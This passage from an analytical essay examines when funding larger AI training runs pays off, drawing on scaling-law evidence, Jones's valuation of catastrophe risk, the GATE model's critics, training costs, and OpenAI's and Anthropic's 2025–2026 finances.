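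If the same work instead becomes automatable all at once, at a compute level equally likely to lie in any of six steps, the first step has a one in six chance of yielding about $900 trillion. Its expected payoff is still $150 trillion, so a funder who cares only about expected payoff should pay the same for it in both cases. But after three steps, a funder in the all-or-nothing case has an even chance of having received nothing, while AI in the gradual case can already do 55% of all tasks. A cautious funder, or one that has to borrow, would therefore stop earlier in the all-or-nothing case.

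GATE's default economy is somewhere between the two. Because unautomated tasks hold back the rest, the first step raises the limit on output by about a third, whereas the fifth more than triples it. Even when each task gets as much compute as possible, training compute has to grow about 230-fold from the start of 2025 before AI can automate anything new. The planner pays for this expensive growth because, under the model's automation function, the later automation is certain, but real investors don't have that certainty and need an estimate of h.

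### Limits and outside criticism

Epoch AI lists GATE's omissions, some of which make the results too optimistic. The model has no limit on training data, and digital workers can do physical tasks without robots. It also leaves out delays in moving data between chips, which could severely limit training beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP, according to research the paper cites. Under GATE's default settings, full automation requires a training run of at least 10^34 effective FLOP, and algorithms can become at most 10,000 times more efficient, so the run needs at least 10^30 actual FLOP, which is within that range.

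Other omissions make the results too cautious. In the model, AI does not speed up research outside chips and algorithms, although many economists expect that to be one of its largest effects. Including it could produce growth so fast that the planner's problem has no stable solution.

Several returns to scale are also assumptions, including that doubling labour and capital exactly doubles output. The figure for how quickly research returns diminish is based mainly on the chess program Stockfish, because it had by far the best data. Epoch AI lists the returns to research among the most important settings, along with T and the width of the automation range.

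The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model in the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* and found little justification for the shape of the automation curve. When Fradkin narrowed the range of compute over which automation happens from 55% to 40% of the total distance, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He found this sensitivity suspicious, though one year is a modest change for a parameter whose value nobody knows. Benzell raised the more serious objection that even the most pessimistic settings the online version allowed produced growth of 10% a year by 2030. If every permitted setting leads to rapid growth, the model can show how a takeoff might unfold but not how likely one is.

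Assuming a single planner also leaves out competition. Benzell pointed out that rival laboratories duplicate each other's training runs, and suggested dividing the model's training compute by five. With the default settings, this would lower the share of tasks AI can do by about 11 percentage points at any moment during the transition. He granted that it might delay automation by only a year. Racing can also lead firms to spend too much overall, while being unable to keep the benefits leads them to spend too little. Fradkin guessed that the second effect is larger.

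Two reviewers whom Epoch AI consulted were more positive. Greenblatt thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how AI earnings pay for new chip factories. Golub, an economist, called it "an impressive achievement" but criticised its fixed relationship between human and AI work, because an AI system that helps experienced staff today might supervise or replace them later. He also doubted that the world necessarily does too little AI research, because firms ignore the risks they create as well as the benefits that go to others.

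### Subtracting the risk of catastrophe

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, estimates the dollar value of avoiding existential risk from AI. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). The total for about 330 million Americans is $33 trillion. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

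Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In his model, people give up some consumption for a decade to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. His baseline assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending could remove up to half of it, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year. It averages 8.1% across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, but is zero in about a third of them.

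These percentages look too high by Jones's own valuation. Ten years at 15.8% adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, but he values removing all the avoidable risk at 0.6 years of GDP. The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on the model, so this problem doesn't affect its use in estimating V.

Let d be the chance that success leads to a catastrophe that kills everyone, and let L be the value of all the lives lost. The net value of success is then

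(1 − d)V − dL

For the United States, L is $3,300 trillion. If V is $100 trillion without the risk, a 1% chance of catastrophe lowers it to $66 trillion, and a chance of about 2.9% reduces it to zero. Above that level, the country shouldn't pay for the run at any price.

The next table gives the stopping point, hV, for h = 5%. The world figures start from the $1,000 trillion estimate based on labour income. They assume that people everywhere value their lives at the same multiple of income as Americans do, so a 1% risk costs about $129 trillion. The firm captures a twentieth of $100 trillion.

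| Chance of catastrophe after success | United States, V = $100 trillion | World, V = $1,000 trillion | Firm, V = $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 trillion | $50 trillion | $250 billion |
| 1% | $3.3 trillion | $43 trillion | $248 billion |
| 2% | $1.6 trillion | $36 trillion | $245 billion |
| 3% | nothing | $29 trillion | $243 billion |
| 5% | nothing | $15 trillion | $238 billion |
| 10% | nothing | nothing | $225 billion |

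Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. In these examples, neither the United States nor the world should fund the run if the risk is 10%.

The $10 million value comes from decisions about small risks and may not apply to a 10% chance of everyone dying. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and counting them would make the loss larger. It leaves out the lives AI might save through better medicine too, each of which is worth as much as a life lost. In an earlier paper, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality. If someone else would build the same system anyway, a funder should count only the risk that its own run adds.

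The firm's stopping point barely changes because the firm can't lose more than it has. A catastrophe would cost it the $5 trillion prize, while nearly all of the $3,300 trillion loss would fall on other people. Counting the deaths of the firm's owners makes little difference. If a million owners each value their life at $10 million, a 3% risk lowers the firm's V by another $300 billion and its stopping point by $15 billion.

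In this example, the firm spends less than the country should if the chance of catastrophe is below about 2.8%, and more than it should if the chance is higher. Golub's doubt about whether the world does too little AI research therefore depends on the size of the risk. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) also compares private and social returns to AI capacity, using a model of competing investors.

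Jones considers the outcome almost certainly inefficient without government intervention, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. The tax would make the firm stop at a lower level of compute, since part of its budget would go to the government. If the research cut the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 2%, the value of success to the United States would rise from slightly below zero to $32 trillion.

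## What each tenfold increase has bought so far

A run that falls short of transformative AI still gives the developer a better model to sell, although most of the stopping points above were calculated as if such a run were worth nothing. Ten times the compute reduces a language model's prediction error by a few percent and roughly triples the length of the tasks it can do, but it may speed up the professionals who use the model by only about 6%.

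### Prediction error

The scaling law behind the Direct Approach gives a language model's error, L, from its number of parameters and the amount of its training text. If a developer always divides its compute between the two in the best way, L depends only on training compute, C:

L = E + a × C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

With the constants from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, E is 1.69 and γ is about 0.15. The best model that can then be trained with 10^24 FLOP has 41 billion parameters, trains on 4 trillion tokens of text, and has an error of 1.911. With 10^25 FLOP, the error is 1.845, only 3.4% lower, but the part of the error above E falls by 30%, from 0.221 to 0.155. Each further tenfold increase in compute cuts that part by another 30%.

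Whether that matters depends on the task. Suppose a model's chance of a mistake at each step of a task also falls by 30%, from 2% to 1.4%. Its success rate on a one-step task rises from 98% to 98.6%, which few users would notice. On a 100-step task where any mistake causes failure, its success rate rises from 13% to 24%. On a 1,000-step task, the larger model still succeeds less than once in a million attempts. The average error also covers a lot of text that nobody would pay to have predicted, such as the boilerplate on web pages.

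### Test scores, task length and working time

Several studies have measured gains closer to what users want. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. It measures scores in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a score of p, because a score can't rise above 100%. It also allows for differences between developers and between release periods. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports simpler trends for two harder tests, GPQA Diamond in science and MATH Level 5 in mathematics, without separating out the effect of better algorithms.

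Others have looked at METR's time horizon, here the length of the tasks a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a task's length is the time it would take a person new to the project. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the developers used nearly the same methods throughout each family. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compares models of different ages, so its slope includes some algorithmic progress, as its author points out.

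*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. It uses three families of Llama models to estimate the effect of compute.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, either without AI or with one of 13 language models, and experts graded the results. An earlier paper with the same title (Merali, 2024) did the same with 300 translators.

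| Measure | Gain from ten times the training compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, all models (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.79 in log-odds, e.g. from 50% to 69% | standard error 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro, larger models of major developers (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.47 in log-odds, e.g. from 50% to 62% | standard error 0.12 |
| GPQA Diamond (Denain) | 12 percentage points | applies above 10^24 FLOP |
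| MATH Level 5 (Denain) | 17 percentage points | much noisier than GPQA Diamond |
| Capability scale (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 0.39 units | 0.28 to 0.46 across the three families |
| Task length, same methods (Whitfill and colleagues) | 2.8 times | two families, some levelling off at the top |
| Task length, models of different ages (forum post) | 5 times, or 3.2 times for GPT models | R² of 0.73; only four GPT models |
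| Professionals' working time (Merali, 2025) | 6% less | not significant (p ≈ 0.31) |
| Grade of the AI's own work (Merali, 2025) | 0.51 points on a seven-point scale | p < 0.01 |
| Translators' speed (Merali, 2024) | 12.3% faster | none given |

Ten times the compute raises a model's score on the capability scale by a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Based on how the scale relates to time horizons, this lets models complete tasks about 4.2 times as long, or between 2.8 and 5.5 times as long using the slopes of individual model families. This is far more than prediction error alone would suggest. If any mistake made a model fail the task, and the chance of a mistake fell by 30%, tasks could become only about 1.4 times as long. Models may be fixing some of their mistakes, or their rate of mistakes may be falling faster than their prediction error.

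Returns on MMLU-Pro seem to shrink with scale. Among the major developers' models, the slope is 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. Part of the difference may come from errors in the compute figures, because those for several large proprietary models are outsiders' estimates. Such errors make a slope look flatter than it is.

Merali's 2025 experiment shows that a better model doesn't always lead to better work. On analytical tasks, the best models scored above 6 out of 7 when they worked alone, while people without AI averaged 3.52. People with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, so they improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. The participants had only a plain chat window with few tools. A firm that let the strong models work alone could have gained much more from scale.

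Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do, so a steady rise on one scale could be an acceleration or a slowdown on another. For a funder, the natural unit for the payoff is money, and only Merali's experiments come close to measuring it that way.

### Ord's analysis of reinforcement learning

The slopes above come mainly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have put more and more compute into a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The resulting "reasoning models", starting with OpenAI's o1, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Their scores therefore also depend on how much compute is used for inference, which means running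 the finished model.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's charts to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning (RL) compute with those from more inference compute. When OpenAI launched o1, it plotted the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, against each kind of compute. It removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both are logarithmic and cover about a hundredfold range. Over that range, more inference raises the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raises it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% with RL alone would take about 10,000 times more compute. A chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, supports this estimate, with the score on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold.

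Ord concludes that ten times more RL compute improves a model about as much as letting it reason for three times as long. Each GPT generation used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last, and other researchers estimate that a gain of this size would take 1,000 times more inference compute. Ord's ratio implies that the same gain would take a million times more RL compute. He thinks one reason is that RL provides very little information, since the model gets a single mark for a long attempt, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token.

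Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first because developers had used so little of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, or by 9%. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that its RL compute already matched its pretraining compute. From that point, another tenfold increase in RL compute would make total training compute 5.5 times as large. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* similarly concluded that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the limit of total training compute within perhaps a year, then grow only about fourfold a year.

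Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL are thin and that the cost of any given capability falls quickly. The first point is serious, because the main evidence is a few curves from one company on one kind of test. Those curves rise by about 0.7 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in RL compute, close to the 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues found for training compute on MMLU-Pro. The tests are too different for a fair comparison, but the similarity suggests that the million-fold figure depends heavily on the rough exchange rates between pretraining, inference and RL.

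Experiments since then also suggest that no single exchange rate exists. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on RL runs and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after RL compute C, R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets the steepness. The ceiling depends on the method, not on the amount of compute. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%.

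*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to play chess, using 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to the share of puzzles solved, but that amount was larger for models with more pretraining. In the smallest set of runs, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A fixed exchange rate therefore leaves out that RL becomes more valuable as pretraining grows. In Ord's favour, RL hardly improved the larger models' chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. It mostly made them more reliable at puzzles they could already sometimes solve, although on hard puzzles it also brought out correct moves that had almost never come up before.

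### A gain per year is not a gain per tenfold increase

AI has improved very quickly since Ord wrote his essay in October 2025. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

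These gains can't all come from larger training runs. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 6.5-fold in the 14 months between the two FrontierMath scores. To explain the whole rise, a tenfold increase in compute would have to add about 8 to the log-odds, ten times the slope on MMLU-Pro. Some of the gap probably comes from the test, because scores rise very steeply if most of the problems are about equally hard. The rest would have to come from better algorithms and data, a larger share of RL, and models that reason for longer. Developers changed all of these at the same time, so we can't tell from a trend over time how much each contributed.

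Comparing models within a family helps isolate the effect of compute, because the methods stay the same. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). At 0.39 units per tenfold increase, compute that grows fivefold a year contributes 0.27 units, or about half of that gain. The lowest and highest slopes from the Llama families give shares of 35% and 59%. Merali gets a similar share, 56%, for the time that professionals save, but the slope behind that estimate could easily be zero.

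Mertens and colleagues attribute much more of the improvement to compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, compute grew about 5,000-fold and the MMLU-Pro score rose from 30% to 85%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Their slope predicts a rise of 2.9 from compute alone. Better methods added 1.0, but GPT-4.5's unusually inefficient use of compute subtracted 1.3. Their data exclude reasoning models, where methods have changed most.

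The split also depends on where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find them by running experiments, which also require compute. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). Whitfill and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's total research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025. A tenfold increase in research compute therefore accompanied a roughly tenfold increase in task length, compared with a 2.8-fold increase for a tenfold larger training run alone. If the assumption is right, a funder who pays only for the final run gets less than half of the historical gain, on a logarithmic scale. *METR Time Horizons* uses the same measure to argue nearly the opposite, that capabilities depend less on compute than people believed,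 because developers' recent gains came from RL that used only a fraction of their training compute.

The cost of running models has fallen just as fast. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In its example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. This supports Epoch AI's reply to Ord. At 13-fold a year, a model that has to reason for 30 times as long as its predecessor costs no more to run after 16 months than the predecessor did at the start. But a developer that wants to sell the newest capability immediately still has to pay the full price.

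### The rule with partial payoffs

Let M be the expected earnings, after running costs, from a model that is better than the last one but not transformative. A run is then worth funding if

hV + M > K

If M were always the same share m of the run's cost, the stopping point would be hV/(1 − m).

The measured slopes don't support expecting a constant share, because the cost rises tenfold at each step while task length only about triples. Suppose that a $1 billion run earns $3 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that M grows in proportion to task length, by a factor of 2.8 per step. The next table compares a firm that gives transformative AI no chance with the firm in the earlier example, for which hV is $250 billion.

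| Run cost | M | Expected profit if h = 0 | Expected profit if hV = $250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | $252 billion |
| $10 billion | $8.5 billion | −$1.5 billion | $248 billion |
| $100 billion | $24 billion | −$76 billion | $174 billion |
| $1 trillion | $67 billion | −$933 billion | −$683 billion |

The first firm stops at about $7 billion. The second stops at about $290 billion, slightly above the $250 billion at which it would stop without partial payoffs. So M can be the only reason to do a small run but matter little for a very large one.

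This result depends heavily on how fast earnings grow. If they grew 6.3-fold per step instead of 2.8-fold, the second firm would break even on the $1 trillion run. Earnings could easily grow faster than task length, since a model that no longer needs supervision is worth much more than one that does. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its capability index. A model that did meet it might earn far more than we would predict from its test scores.

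Falling prices reduce what a model earns. If its price drops 13-fold a year and its sales volume stays constant, its total revenue equals less than five months of sales at the initial price. The developer has to sell much more as the price falls, or recover its costs quickly. M should include only the extra earnings from the new model, because customers who switch from the developer's previous model would have paid anyway.

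### What the slopes say about h

Two funders could accept every slope in the first table and still disagree about whether training a model that transforms the economy would take 10^31 or 10^36 FLOP. The slopes describe how models improve, but not how good a model has to be to have that effect.

Someone who has a view about that threshold can use a slope to turn it into an estimate of h. Let p be the chance that the next tenfold increase in task length is enough for transformative AI, and let s be the number of tenfold increases in task length that one tenfold increase in compute buys. Then, for small chances,

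h ≈ s × p

If p is 20%, the slope from Whitfill and colleagues (s = 0.45) gives an h of 9%, and the forum post's steeper slope (s = 0.69) gives 14%. The measured s is uncertain by perhaps a factor of two, and p is a judgement about the economy.

Uncertainty in s has a larger effect when extrapolating to a particular threshold. The forum post speculates that superintelligence would mean doing tasks that take a person 100 years. Its trend reaches tasks of 2.5 months at 10^31 FLOP and 100 years at about 10^35 FLOP. Starting from the same 2.5-month point, the slope from Whitfill and colleagues would reach 100 years only at about 10^37 FLOP, which would require two more tenfold increases.

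A curve that levelled off would be evidence for a lower h, but the flattening may come too late to help. Shen and colleagues found that they couldn't reliably identify the ceiling of an RL curve from runs that stopped before reaching it. Predictions over shorter distances are more reliable. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly predicted its performance at 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that predictions at twice the compute are reliable for mathematics, but less so for coding and planning. A funder deciding on a tenfold increase has to predict more than three doublings ahead.

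## What the largest runs have cost and earned

By late 2026, the final training run of a leading model probably cost about $5 billion. That is roughly a tenth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute that year, and most of the rest goes to experiments and running finished models. The cost of the next tenfold increase in training compute depends on how many of these expenses grow with it.

### The run, the research and the data centre

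The method that gives a training cost of about $1.3 million for GPT-3 also works for later models. Epoch AI puts the training compute of GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and of Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, at about 4 × 10^26. xAI trained Grok 3 on Nvidia's H100 chips. If these run at 40% of their top speed for two years, a dollar buys about 5.5 × 10^17 FLOP, twice as much as with GPT-3's chips, and Grok 3 would have cost about $720 million. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the generation of chips between GPT-3's and the H100, so that run should have cost between $38 million and $78 million.

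The best guide to the cost of the largest training run in late 2026 is Epoch AI's finding that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the run would cost $3.9 billion if we extrapolate from GPT-3's cost, or $6.5 billion from Grok 3's. The calculations below use $5 billion.

Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run in 2025 was about right. The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024 was about a twentieth of what Grok 3 cost. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's projection that a run would cost as much as US GDP by June 2026 was about 6,000 times too high.

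Research costs far more than the final run. OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. The 2025 figure is about 12 times the cost of a run the size of Grok 3. Cotra assumed that a whole project costs two to ten times as much as its final run, but OpenAI's figure covers research for several models. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop it.

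OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, including compute for serving customers. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

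A data centre's builder has to pay up front for chips that will be used for several years. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost as high as $50 billion, according to The Information. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate, building that capacity would cost about $72 billion, more than four times what OpenAI spent on compute that year.

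### How many tenfold increases are left

Cotra's ceiling on spending for a single run is 1% of US GDP, which is now about $300 billion. The next table shows how many more tenfold increases in spending it would take to reach that ceiling and to reach all of US GDP.

| What the spending covers | Level in 2026 | Tenfold increases to $300 billion | Tenfold increases to $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
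| One final run | $5 billion | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| One developer's compute for a year | $50 billion | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| The industry's AI investment for a year | $1 trillion | already past it | 1.5 |

If h is 5%, the 1.8 tenfold increases left for a final run add up to a 9% chance of success. Spending all of US GDP would raise that only to 18%. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would improve these odds, but higher spending can't add much more.

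If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a final training run will cost $300 billion in early 2030 and as much as US GDP in late 2033. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly projects that the largest models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars if current trends continue.

Part of this growth needs no new money, because a developer can move compute from other uses to the final run. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two more years. Developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will reach about 80% within five years. After that, Epoch AI calculates, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the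 industry more than doubled its investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion. This would be possible only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster.

A government could raise more money at once. If the United States spent $244 billion a year for three years, matching the Apollo programme's peak share of GDP, it could pay for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that a national project pooling all the chips US companies were likely to buy anyway would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI's overall estimate is 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the training compute of Grok 3.

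But the largest runs have grown since Grok 3. At fivefold growth a year, they would have reached about 7 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, so the national project would add only 1.5 orders of magnitude. With an h of 5%, its chance of success is about 7%. The project would spend $730 billion over three years. Even if the chips were useless afterwards, it would break even at a V of about $10 trillion, a tenth of the value that the earlier examples assumed for society.

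Power probably wouldn't stop such a project. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7, but power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The generators would cost around $8 billion, so the government could pay a large premium for speed. Chips are a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that chip production would allow a run of about 9 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. That range is one to three orders of magnitude above the level of late 2026. A war over Taiwan, which might be the reason for a national project, could also cut off the chip supply.

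### What the models earned

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated how much OpenAI made while GPT-5 was its flagship model, from August to December 2025. OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products and spent about $4 billion on the compute to run them, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. In January 2026 they had estimated a gross profit of about $3 billion, but they then learned that running the models cost more than they had thought. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of the $2 billion, and OpenAI also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue.

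In the four months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development. Gross profit therefore covered about 40% of that spending, though this share is only approximate. Many customers would have kept paying for OpenAI's older models, so the amount that GPT-5 itself added, M in the stopping rule, was less than $2 billion. But OpenAI could also use some of the research for later models, so not all of the $5 billion should be counted against GPT-5. GPT-5 might have paid for itself if it had stayed ahead of its competitors longer, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

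Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the economics more favourably. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes his example of a company that trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. The company also trains a $1 billion model in 2024, so its accounts show a large loss even though the first model earned twice what it cost to train. GPT-5 doesn't seem to have done that well, but if every model did, M would always be greater than K, and each run would be worth making even if h were zero.

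Anthropic's own accounts have moved towards his example. In December 2025 the company expected to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026 it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, according to its filing for a stock market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit while paying for the development of its next models. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge for the increased value of the company's convertible notes. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

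Revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The total is a little inflated, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its own share. Superforecasters had expected the two companies to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

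These figures suggest that earnings can grow much faster with scale than task length does. OpenAI's revenue grew from about $13 billion in 2025 to an annual rate of over $40 billion by August 2026. Its compute budget also roughly tripled, from $16 billion to $50 billion. At that ratio, a tenfold increase in compute spending goes with a nearly tenfold increase in revenue. The earlier example assumed only a 2.8-fold increase, and its $1 trillion run would have broken even with a 6.3-fold increase.

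But larger training runs didn't cause all of this growth. Most of the compute in these budgets isn't for final runs, and customers were still discovering what the existing models could do. You and Bye attribute revenue growth to both progress and diffusion, and they expect that revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving. They also think the surge of 2026 may have come from coding agents crossing a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, much as ChatGPT did in 2022. If so, the next surge depends on whether models can reach another threshold. At threefold growth a year, the two companies' revenue would match the size of the world economy in about six years, so either growth must slow before then or the economy must change radically.

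Revenue growth may already be slowing. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, when price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. OpenAI's revenue rose only 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, according to Tech Brew's *The frontier race upset*, before picking up in July. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI also cut the prices of two recent models as corporate customers moved work to cheaper Chinese models.

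### What a budget implies about h

The stopping rule also works backwards. If a firm pays K for a run that will earn M, and M doesn't cover the cost, then the lowest h that justifies the run is

h = (K − M) / V

The next table gives this value for several run costs, mostly with the firm's V of $5 trillion from the earlier examples.

| Run cost | V = $1 trillion, no earnings | V = $5 trillion, no earnings | V = $5 trillion, earnings cover 40% | V = $5 trillion, earnings cover 90% |
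|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| $50 billion | 5% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| $300 billion | 30% | 6% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| $1 trillion | 100% | 20% | 12% | 2% |

A firm can therefore justify paying for a $5 billion run even if it thinks transformative AI is very unlikely. Someone who puts h at 5% and someone who puts it at 14% should both fund it. If V is $5 trillion and the run has no other earnings, they disagree only about runs that cost between $250 billion and $700 billion, and both refuse anything more expensive.

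The option to wait greatly raises the required h. If costs fall fourfold a year and no rival would make the run in the meantime, paying $50 billion now requires an h of about 11%, rather than 1%. If the model earns 40% of its cost during the wait, the required h drops to about 6%. A 50% chance that a rival would otherwise make the same run lowers it from 11% to just under 2%. Today's budgets are easier to explain by competition and ordinary sales than by great confidence that the next run will transform the economy.

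Anthropic needs even less confidence in a large payoff to justify its current spending, because revenue covers 97% of its operating costs. It loses $567 million a quarter, or about $2.3 billion a year. A 0.05% chance each year of a $5 trillion payoff would justify that loss.

The company's commitments for later years are much larger. Nolan reports that they total $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If Anthropic had to pay all of this over five years, and its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and all went towards the commitments, it would still be short by $555 billion. With a V of $5 trillion, it would need an 11% chance of success over those five years to justify the gap. Longer contracts, or reselling compute it didn't need, would reduce that figure, while salaries and other costs would raise it. If revenue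 grew to several hundred billion dollars a year, Anthropic could pay the whole amount without building transformative AI.

### Too little compute or too much

Executives disagree about whether it is worse to spend too much or to move too slowly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of moving too slowly was greater. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its filing. Mowshowitz describes the company's core plan as using AI to improve AI, and says it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Zuckerberg and Anthropic both treat a smaller budget as a risk of losing the prize, which corresponds to a high q in the rule for waiting.

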